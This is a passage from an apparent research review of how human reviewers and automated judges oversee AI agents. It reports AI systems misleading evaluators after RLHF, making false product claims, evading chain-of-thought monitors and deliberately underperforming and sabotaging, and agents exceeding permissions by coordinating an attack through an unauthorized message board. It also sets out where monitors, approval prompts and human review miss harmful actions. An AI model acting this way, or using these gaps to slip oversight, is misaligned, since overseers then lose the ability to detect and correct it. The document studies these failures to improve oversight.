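Lang and colleagues tried this with an artificial reviewer in four versions of their software examples. Ordinary training failed in all four. Training that accounted for the reviewer's partial view found the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. Real reviewers are harder to model, because their beliefs differ and nobody forms a belief about every state of a computer. The researchers suggest modelling only what reviewers expect about the features that matter to them, an idea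 related to *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

### Reviewers with three or ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people could judge a model's work before and after the model's RLHF training. The models were small language models that gave single answers, not agents. For a reading task, 35 evaluators hired online had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was correct. They could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and the model's argument for its answer. For a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own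 tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

The reading model was trained against one of two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on this kind of task, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which stood in for the simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

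| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in true accuracy | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators in the task-specific setting ended up doing worse than chance, which for two reading answers means being wrong more than half the time. This was not because they made less effort. The reading evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540). When Wen and colleagues trained a model on actual correctness, its accuracy improved and its errors misled people far less often.

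### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), found serious problems in the training code. The code cut the reading passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never saw the passages. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could judge only how convincing an argument sounded. The code also shortened about a third of the programming problems.

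Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, using a newer model and giving the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and reward rose with it. When they shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although reward no longer rose at its expense. So the original pattern depended partly on the older model or some other detail of the set-up. They did not retrain the models for the other two settings or repeat the human study.

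Wen and colleagues replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that popular training software often shortens texts this way. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate reviewers who don't have time to check a long document.

A reward model that isn't given the passage is an extreme case of the partial view that Lang and colleagues analysed, and restoring the passage led to higher rewards for correct answers. The human results still show that people misjudged these particular models more often after training, but they are weak evidence of how often a competent developer's training would have that effect. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) reports that, among six public models, those trained on preferences gave faked answers no more often than those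 trained only on examples, though six models are too few to detect a modest difference.

### Reviewers who learn what happened next

Experiments with shopping assistants avoid the problem of the missing passage because the model knows the products' features and the customer doesn't. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chat models to advise simulated customers on which product to buy. When customers rated the advice right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while the true value of their purchases fell. A related paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), measured how often a model claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. After training on satisfaction, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the model's information showed that the feature was missing, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when the information didn't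 mention the feature.

*RLHS* also trained a model on ratings from simulated customers who had learned whether their purchase met their needs. Then 200 real people each used one of the two models and rated its advice before and after learning the outcome. Buyers could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
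| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, shoppers rated the two models almost equally. Their ratings differed clearly once they learned just one more fact, whether a product had a certain feature. This supports waiting before counting a user's approval. But a fault in code an agent wrote may take weeks to appear, and the user may never connect it with the agent.

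### Time, tools, the full record and help from a model

Wen and colleagues didn't vary their time limits, so their study can't show how much hurried reviews would improve with more time. The labels for *TRAIL*'s long runs, discussed earlier, still had systematic faults after about two hours of work on each run.

Tools help only if the reviewer knows what to look for. Wen and colleagues' programmers could run any test, but in a pilot study they wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, whereas the benchmark has 34 per problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in a controlled study of 36 people who did programming tasks with an agent. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes silently faulty. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the silent faults. Some ran only generic checks, and others found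 evidence of the fault but misread it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. Showing them the full record may not fix this, because an observation that the reviewer overlooks adds nothing to *O(s)* in practice. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of a computer-use agent. Participants missed small but important errors in a detailed display of the agent's steps. A new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. A developer who used their verdicts as training data would get them sooner, but the verdicts would be about as accurate as before.

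Help written by a model can also draw reviewers towards the model's opinion. *Confirmation bias* (2025) concludes from two studies of people judging with AI help that it is hard to assist someone who already has an answer from a system known to be usually right. In a trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI-written critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have drawn the ratings together, but with only four people the narrower range could be chance.

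Another option is to have a model read the whole run during training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained an agent alongside a monitor that looks for deception in the complete record. A third model, the verifier, checks each accusation. If the record supports it, the monitor receives a reward *c* and the agent receives a penalty. The monitor gets nothing for correctly reporting no deception, and loses *c* for a false accusation or a missed deception. Li and colleagues prove that accurate reporting remains the monitor's best strategy as long as the verifier's expected score is less than *c*/2 away from the correct one for every possible run and report, so a low average error isn't enough. Honesty is also the agent's best strategy only if the penalties outweigh what it gains from misleading the reviewer.

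The method beat the strongest alternative by 26.0% at reducing deception in role-playing tasks. It also raised the rate of success without deception by 15.3% on search questions and 39.8% in a simulated shop. The gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one. However, the models were small, with four to eight billion parameters, and language models served as both monitor and verifier. The method also depends on a record that contains evidence of the deception.

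### The agent's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text can show a reviewer or an automated monitor things that the actions don't. For example, an agent might write "the export failed, but the summary can leave that out" and then report success. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, a 2025 paper with several OpenAI co-authors called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

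OpenAI reported on 3 September 2026 that this check had weakened. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model controls what it writes in its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Forkast, a trade publication, gives the score for such control as 60.9%, up from 16.1%. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected by OpenAI's internal monitors.

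OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. However, the model's system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports tests both with and without such pressure, and a decline in monitorability in the company's standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial". Astra reportedly does more of its computation internally. Several safety experts told Fortune, in *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because they feared other companies would take this design further until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

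The earlier example shows why a partial decline could matter. If the written reasoning exposes half of an agent's false claims, a false claim earns 0.44 on average and honesty earns more. If it exposes only a quarter, a false claim earns 0.63 and training favours false claims again. Rewarding an agent for reasoning that looks honest wouldn't solve this, because training would then improve how the reasoning looks to reviewers too.

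OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If the monitor that raised those flags relied on the model's reasoning, some of the drop could have come from misbehaviour becoming harder to see. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

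## Checking automated judges against human labels

An automated monitor can read every run from beginning to end, which no team of reviewers could do, but a developer needs to know how often it is wrong. Usually, people label a sample of runs, an LLM judge grades the same runs, and the developer compares the verdicts. If the judge agrees with the human labels often enough, it grades the thousands of runs that nobody will read. A program can check some results without a judge. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to check whether an agent left the right data in a set of simulated apps, and LLM judges to assess the interaction that led there.

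### Errors that judges had flagged

For *Counsel*, Pisupati and colleagues had LLM judges look for errors in 185 customer-service runs and 40 data-analysis runs. The judges were two models, one of them run at two levels of reasoning effort. A judge saw only the step it was checking and everything before it. The annotators, who could read the whole run, then checked each error the judges flagged and the explanation given for it.

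| Judge | Flags | Right place, sound explanation | Right place, poor explanation | Should not have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| All | 1,131 | 49% | 26% | 25% |

Three-quarters of the flags pointed to a real error, but only half also explained it properly. The paper's abstract gives higher figures for the strongest judge, about 88% for location and 65% for reasoning. Pooling the published counts gives 87% and 60% for Qwen3.

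A flag with a poor explanation may be good enough for a developer who will read that step anyway. It is worse as training material, because an agent trained on written critiques would learn the wrong lesson. Some of the mistaken flags probably came from the judges' instructions to report any error, including steps that were merely inefficient.

The annotators agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78. This measure resembles kappa but can handle more than two labellers. However, the score covers only the 15 runs that all three annotators labelled. A single annotator labelled each of the other 210, and a senior annotator reviewed decisions from time to time. The judge's explanation may also have anchored all three annotators.

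In a small follow-up experiment, Pisupati and colleagues gave 20 human-approved critiques as examples to a judge supervising a customer-service agent. The judge could ask the agent to redo an action once. The agent's average score rose by a small but statistically significant amount. Critiques that people had rejected brought no significant gain, and neither did showing the examples to the agent itself.

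### Errors that nobody flagged

Precision is the share of a judge's flags that are right, and recall is the share of real errors that it flags. Because the *Counsel* annotators reviewed only flags, their labels measure precision and say little about recall. Suppose a set of runs has 1,000 steps, 100 of which contain an error:

| | Flags | Correct flags | Precision | Errors missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
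| Judge A | 50 | 45 | 90% | 55 | 45% |
| Judge B | 120 | 84 | 70% | 16 | 84% |

People who check only the flags would prefer judge A, which missed more than half of the errors. To estimate how many errors A missed, they have to read some of the 950 steps it didn't flag. If they read 100 of these at random and find six errors, the best estimate is that A missed 57. Because six is a small number, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 21 missed errors to 120, which puts A's recall between 27% and 68%. Measuring missed errors therefore takes much more reading than measuring false alarms.

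The *Counsel* data do set an upper limit on recall, because all the judges graded the same runs. GPT-OSS-120B at high effort correctly located 362 errors, while Qwen3, the most precise of the three, located only 216. If the annotators labeled a given step the same way regardless of which judge had flagged it, Qwen3 missed at least 146 errors and its recall was at most 60%. Any errors that both models missed would lower its recall further.

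### Judges with equal accuracy and opposite faults

Both kinds of mistake are visible when people label every run in a sample. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this for 931 runs of agents operating Android phones. Two to four graduate students independently marked each run as a success or a failure. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time on average, and the students settled disagreements by discussion.

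The researchers then tested 30 judges, pairing each of five models with each of six methods of presenting a run. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The best judge was Gemini 3 Flash with the simplest method, which provides the agent's actions and up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall. The method from SPA-Bench, an earlier benchmark for phone agents, shows the judge every screenshot with the agent's taps marked.

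| Judge | Accuracy | Successes rejected (of 492) | Failures accepted (of 439) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple method, Gemini 3 Flash | 90.9% | 18 | 67 |
| *AgentRewardBench* method, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 84.9% | 23 | 118 |
| SPA-Bench method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.7% | 106 | 36 |

The last two judges are almost equally accurate, but one accepted more than three times as many failures as the other. In most of its worst mistakes, Qwen either missed a condition in the request, such as a car park having to be the *nearest* one, or accepted a task that the agent had only partly done.

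Which type of error matters more depends on how the judge is used. Lù and colleagues prioritized precision because they had training in mind. But Wang and colleagues found that a judge's precision did not predict whether it would rank 24 agents in the same order as people did. F1, which also counts rejected successes, predicted this very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

The evidence for favouring precision in training is suggestive. Wang and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning, using different judges to provide the reward. Two of the judges were each 88.8% accurate on the relevant tasks, but one was right about 93.7% of the runs it accepted and the other about 80.2%. At their best points in training, the agent trained with the more precise judge solved 42.6% of a set of easy tasks and the other agent solved 39.9%. The two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the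 end of training. A more accurate judge, at 92.2%, produced an agent that solved 45.4% of the easy tasks.

Once people have measured a judge's mistakes, a developer can correct its totals by the same reasoning as for METR's maintainers. If the judge accepts a share *a* of all runs, a share *r* of the successes and a share *f* of the failures, the true success rate is

$$q=\frac{a-f}{r-f}$$

For the best phone judge, *r* is 96.3% and *f* is about 15.3%. If it accepts 60% of a new batch of runs, the true success rate is about 55%. This estimate holds only if the judge's error rates are the same on the new runs as on the labelled ones.

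### The whole run or one screenshot at a time

A judge's error rates can change when the agent changes. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks in 26 simulated iPhone apps that hold one fictional person's messages, bank records and travel plans. GPT-5.4 Mini read each whole run and judged whether the agent had succeeded. It agreed with people on 89% of 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6 (kappa 0.77), but on only 75% of runs by Gemini 3 Flash and 81% of runs by GPT-5.4 Mini. People labelled just 32 runs for each of the last two agents, so some of the drop may be due to chance, but it is a reason to label a fresh sample for each new agent.

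Jang and colleagues also tried a judge that examined each step separately. Each task had about eight criteria on average, and this judge counted a criterion as met if any single step appeared to meet it. It agreed with people on whether the agent succeeded only 80% of the time (kappa 0.61). It wrongly marked 188 criteria as met, compared with 79 for the whole-run judge. On average, it marked 83% of the criteria as met, while people marked 70%.

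The method makes this leniency likely even if the judge rarely errs at any one step. If it has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting a criterion at each step, and the mistakes are independent, its chance of doing so at least once in a 30-step run is 1 − 0.99<sup>30</sup>, or 26%. The step-based judge also never withdraws credit, so if an agent adds the right item to a shopping cart and later removes it, the criterion still counts as met.

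Despite being a larger model, the full GPT-5.4 agreed least with people of the six models tested as whole-run judges, with a kappa of 0.51. It rejected 27 runs that people had accepted and accepted only one that they had rejected.

Agreement with people also depended on the kind of question. The published whole-run judge disagreed with people on 15% of the criteria about whether the agent had reported the right answer. It disagreed on none of the criteria about whether the agent had tapped or selected something, though there were only 27 of these. *OSWorld-Pro* found a similar difference between judging whether a subgoal was complete and whether it was feasible.

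### How far human agreement limits a judge's score

The best phone judge matched the final labels, which the students settled on after discussion, 90.9% of the time. The students matched each other 88.4% of the time. These figures don't show that the judge was better than a student, because one measures agreement with the students' joint decision and the other measures agreement between individuals.

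When two students disagreed about a yes-or-no question, the final label had to match one of them. On average, a student matched the final label in the 88.4% of cases where the two students agreed and in half of the remaining 11.6%, or about 94% in all. The best judge was three points worse. The comparison somewhat favours the students, since their own votes helped decide the final label.

If a judge is tested against labels from single annotators, their mistakes do limit its score. Suppose each person is right with probability *p* and people err independently. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

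$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.884 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.94$$

A judge that was always right would match one such person 94% of the time, and the other 6% would be that person's mistakes. A perfect judge would therefore agree with a person more often than two people agree with each other. But this calculation fails if people tend to make the same mistakes. If every reviewer misses a message sent to the wrong contact, a judge that catches it is marked wrong, and a judge that also misses it is marked right. The judge whose mistakes are most like the reviewers' could then score highest.

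Even this rough limit can't be calculated for *iOSWorld*. Its four annotators labelled separate sets of runs, so their agreement with each other can't be measured. The judge's kappa with individual annotators ranged from 0.64 to 0.92, which could reflect differences between the annotators or between the runs they labelled.

### Rare errors behind a good average

Badave and colleagues compared how an LLM judge and human reviewers labeled five types of hallucination in their industrial runs. The judge and the reviewers agreed on whether a run contained any hallucination in 78.6% of cases. The results varied widely by type.

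| Type of error | Runs in which the reviewer found it | Runs in which the judge found it too | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural (skips a required step or claims to have done it) | 95 | 78 | 81% | 0.61 |
| Factual (contradicts the data) | 65 | 50 | 83% | 0.60 |
| Scope (acts outside the agent's role) | 49 | 33 | 89% | 0.66 |
| Logical (conclusion doesn't follow) | 21 | 4 | 90% | 0.21 |
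| Referential (cites something absent from the record) | 17 | 3 | 91% | 0.18 |

Raw agreement is highest for the two error types that the judge almost always missed, because those errors are rare. A judge that never reported a referential error would have agreed with the reviewers in 92% of runs, more often than the real judge did.

Badave and colleagues think the low kappas partly reflect real ambiguity, since two qualified reviewers may disagree about whether a claim is invented or a bad inference. Because only one person reviewed each run, the study can't separate ambiguity from mistakes by the judge. The judge's instructions may also have lowered agreement, because they described referential errors as references to things that don't exist, while the study's definition also covers references to earlier results that the agent never obtained.

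These errors aren't necessarily the most serious, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare error, such as emailing one customer's records to another. Suppose this happens in one run in 200. A random sample of 300 labelled runs will contain one or two cases on average, and a judge could miss both and still match the human labels more than 99% of the time. To be 95% confident that a judge misses fewer than one in ten cases, a developer would need to see it catch about 29 in a row. Finding that many would mean reading about 5,800 random runs, which would take nearly 1,000 hours at ten minutes each.

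Some of a judge's blind spots are common. For example, a judge may overlook a correction that the user asked for, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues found for chat models. A sample of ordinary size is enough to reveal common blind spots if people label for them.

### Choosing which runs people read

Developers can save reviewers' time by picking runs that are likely to repay reading. Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026), in *Signals*, do this with cheap checks that need no language model. Some checks search the conversation for certain phrases and for repetition:

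- *Misalignment*: the user rephrases, corrects or restates the request.
- *Stagnation*: the conversation goes on without visible progress, for example because the agent keeps giving nearly the same reply.
- *Disengagement*: the user gives up or asks for a human.
- *Satisfaction*: the user says thank you, confirms success or says goodbye.

Others search the record of the agent's actions for *failures*, such as a tool call that returns nothing, and for *loops*, such as repeated calls with the same input. The last group detects rate limits, outages and similar outside problems. Chen and colleagues leave this group out when choosing runs, because these problems don't show how well the agent made decisions.

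They tested the method on customer-service runs with simulated users, selecting 100 runs in each of three ways. Three annotators, who didn't know how each run had been selected, decided by majority vote whether it gave a developer enough evidence for at least one plausible idea about improving the agent.

| How the runs were chosen | Failed runs | Informative runs | Informative, among failures | Informative, among successes |
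|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 37 | 54% | 76% | 41% |
| At least ten user messages | 70 | 74% | 84% | 50% |
| By signals | 52 | 82% | 96% | 67% |

Signals clearly beat random selection, finding about one and a half times as many informative runs for the same amount of reading. They also did better among successful runs, so the gain doesn't come only from finding more failures. Their lead over the simple rule about ten messages is less certain, because a difference between 82% and 74% could easily be chance in samples of this size. "Informative" is also a loose standard. The three annotators labeled between 57% and 74% of the runs informative, and their agreement was moderate (0.477 on Gwet's AC1, which is less distorted than kappa when one answer is much more common than the other).

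Such a sample is useful for finding problems but misleading about how the agent usually performs. It would also give the wrong precision for a judge. If a judge accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures, 88% of the runs it accepts are real successes with the mix of runs in the random sample. For the same judge, the figure is 81% with the signal-based mix and 66% with the mix of long conversations.

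A developer can correct for this by also reading some runs without signals and weighting each run by the number of runs it represents. Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs show a signal, and people read 50 of those and 50 of the rest. They find 30 failures in the first group and five in the second, an unweighted failure rate of 35%. But each run in the first group represents four runs, and each in the second represents 16. The weighted estimate is therefore 120 failures with a signal (30 × 4) and 80 without one (5 × 16), or about 20% of all runs.

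The same bias enters training data if preference data is built from the selected runs, as Chen and colleagues suggest. They use satisfaction signals to find examples of good work. As with Kongsilp's shopping agents, a failed task could be mistaken for good work because the user said thank you. A human reviewer may catch that mistake if the record shows the failure. But she can't catch a failure that set off no signal, such as a deleted test that the user never noticed, unless some of the runs she reads are chosen at random. Weighting the runs can't fix this, because it can't make up for a kind of run that nobody read.

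## Approving an agent's actions and reading its logs

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked its users by default for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

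Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions gave blanket approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic thinks that users move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though people who stay for 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start. Users who give blanket approval also have no requests to refuse, so they have to interrupt the agent to stop it.

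### What a 97% approval rate can hide

Users may approve 97% of requests because nearly all of them are safe, because they have stopped reading them, or for both reasons. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which five are harmful, and two reviewers each approve 970:

| | Careful reviewer | Hurried reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests rejected (of 5) | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless requests rejected (of 995) | 25 | 29 |
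| Harmful requests approved | 0 | 4 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

The approval rate depends almost entirely on how often the reviewers approve harmless requests. A reviewer who rejected every harmful request and no others would approve 99.5%, more than either of these two.

Anthropic takes the higher rejection rate for plans as a sign that users examine plans more closely, but a plan also gives users more to disagree with, and they may reject one just to change a detail.

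To tell the two reviewers apart, a developer could have someone else judge a random sample of the approved requests. This is slow when harm is rare, because 200 of the hurried reviewer's approvals would contain fewer than one harmful request on average. Review times help a little. A reviewer who spends two seconds on every request, however complicated, is probably not reading them, but a slower reviewer may still miss harmful ones. The most direct test is to plant harmful requests and count how many the reviewer stops.

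Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

Testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The low overall rate is good evidence that people can approve requests without noticing what they are approving, since the commands were meant to be obvious. The decline over a session is less certain, because the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through quickly.

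Anthropic used the same commands to test auto mode. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 937 of the commands (89.0%) and let 116 through. The human testers had stopped six of those 116, so adding their decisions to the classifier's would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%.

These results come from a company explaining a change to its own product, and they favour the classifier in some ways. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so developers at work may be more careful. The post also doesn't give the share of harmless commands that the classifier blocked in this test, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests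 for approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a language model graded the harm.

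### What people catch when they supervise an agent

Supervision involves more than approving single commands. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, introduced earlier for its redesigned display, also reports how well people supervised a running agent. Twelve employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent operates a web browser. Each supervised three tasks at once and could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and refuse irreversible actions.

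Despite these controls, 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts at it failed. In another task, a participant asked for extra items with a pizza. The agent's log listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

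In the final experiment of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 other people judged finished runs, half with the original interface and half with the new one. Each person saw four correct and four incorrect answers and had about five minutes for each. The counts in the first two rows below were calculated from the published averages.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
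| Wrong answers caught (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Correct answers accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that users of the original interface rejected. The largest change was in how sure people felt when they were wrong, but its size is uncertain because there were only 11 such cases with each interface.

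In an earlier round of the study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. But a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out correctly. For example, the agent might search the right website and then read the wrong line of the page.

Visible failures are much easier to catch than silent ones. In the programming study *Looks Fine to Me*, participants often missed silent faults but readily identified faulty work when a check failed in front of them. In interviews with 12 people before the experiment, some described working with agents in ways that would make silent faults easy to miss. One, who watched YouTube while the agent worked, said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless". Some chose not to check tasks they considered low-stakes, which is sensible if they were right about the stakes.

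Supervision can also make people more cautious. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied web pages designed to manipulate users, for example through hidden terms or options selected in advance. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised an agent. Much of the improvement came from people ending the task when the agent did something unexpected. Ending a task prevents harm but leaves the work undone, so a fair test should count completed tasks as well as avoided manipulation. The participants also concentrated on the agent's actions and noticed less of the rest of the page.

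None of these studies is large, and most participants worked on tasks chosen by researchers. But the studies all found that people can have every control they need and still not recognize when to use it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore recommends measuring what overseers detect, how well they intervene, how much time and effort this takes, and whether the situation recovers.

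### Whether supervising an agent weakens the supervisor

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse with use, because "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to pursue her own goal while checking an agent that produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than she can read them. She answers so many requests that she stops paying attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Because the agent does the work, she also gets less practice at it and becomes worse at judging whether it is done well. She is then least prepared for the rare, difficult cases that most need her judgement, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation.

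The evidence that attention fades is fairly good. Anthropic's test with planted commands also suggests this, with the caveat about quick clickers. The claim that experts take shortcuts has some support too. Mitchell and her co-authors cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

The claim that people lose the skill itself has much weaker support. The paper relies on research into other kinds of automation, users' own accounts, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. That study didn't test people supervising agents, and reduced connectivity during a task someone has handed over may not mean they are less capable afterward. The paper describes no study that followed people supervising agents for months to see whether they caught fewer errors.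 A study could test this by giving developers the same kinds of planted faults before and after six months of working with agents, and comparing their results with those of developers who had kept writing their own code.

Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more often doesn't refute the claim, since it doesn't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

Mitchell and her co-authors consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it is still working. This difference makes supervising agents harder to learn, but it doesn't mean people can't learn it. Mitchell and her co-authors also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because a tired reviewer may not read them or may simply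 accept them. The accuracy figures for the new Magentic-UI display support this doubt.

### Asking people less often

If reviewers' attention runs out, it makes sense to reserve it for the few decisions that need it. Mitchell and her co-authors propose limiting what an agent may do without approval, automating checks that don't require judgement, and reviewing related actions together. They also suggest having reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, giving them breaks, and occasionally testing them with planted errors. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers in this way is a form of workplace surveillance.

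This approach works well when most actions are harmless. In the earlier example, one request in 200 was harmful. Suppose an automated check catches 89% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones (the 2% figure is invented). It would send a reviewer about 24 of the 1,000 requests, four or five of them harmful. She can check 24 requests carefully, and she has a reason to, because roughly one in five is harmful.

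If only actions with serious consequences needed approval, the list would be shorter still. When Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls asking afterwards "notification rather than control", so the agent has to ask before it takes such an action.

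The danger is that nobody sees what the check lets through. A full review would not have helped much in Anthropic's test, where people stopped only six of the classifier's 116 misses. Rested reviewers with a short list might do better, so a developer could add a few randomly chosen requests to the list. This would also show whether the check was missing something new. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves.

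### Reading the record afterwards

Reviewers who read logs after a run don't keep an agent waiting, but they may have far more to read. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two people from METR and one from Redwood Research tried to find out what the agents had done and why. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

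The three investigators' main sources were a copy of the message board that the agents had set up without permission, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even one million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Working ten hours a day, the investigators could have read between three and four transcripts of that length in full.

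How the transcripts were chosen also affected the findings. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can miss agents whose part in the events looked different. After the investigators pointed this out, OpenAI searched for any agent that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts for the last visit, some of which were already in the first set. METR revised and expanded its report considerably as a result.

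To check that this set was nearly complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, though parts of many transcripts were missing. Random sampling is an efficient way to measure coverage, but it can't rule out rare events. Even if all 100 messages had been traceable, up to about 3% of the board's messages, or around 2,000, could have come from agents outside the set.

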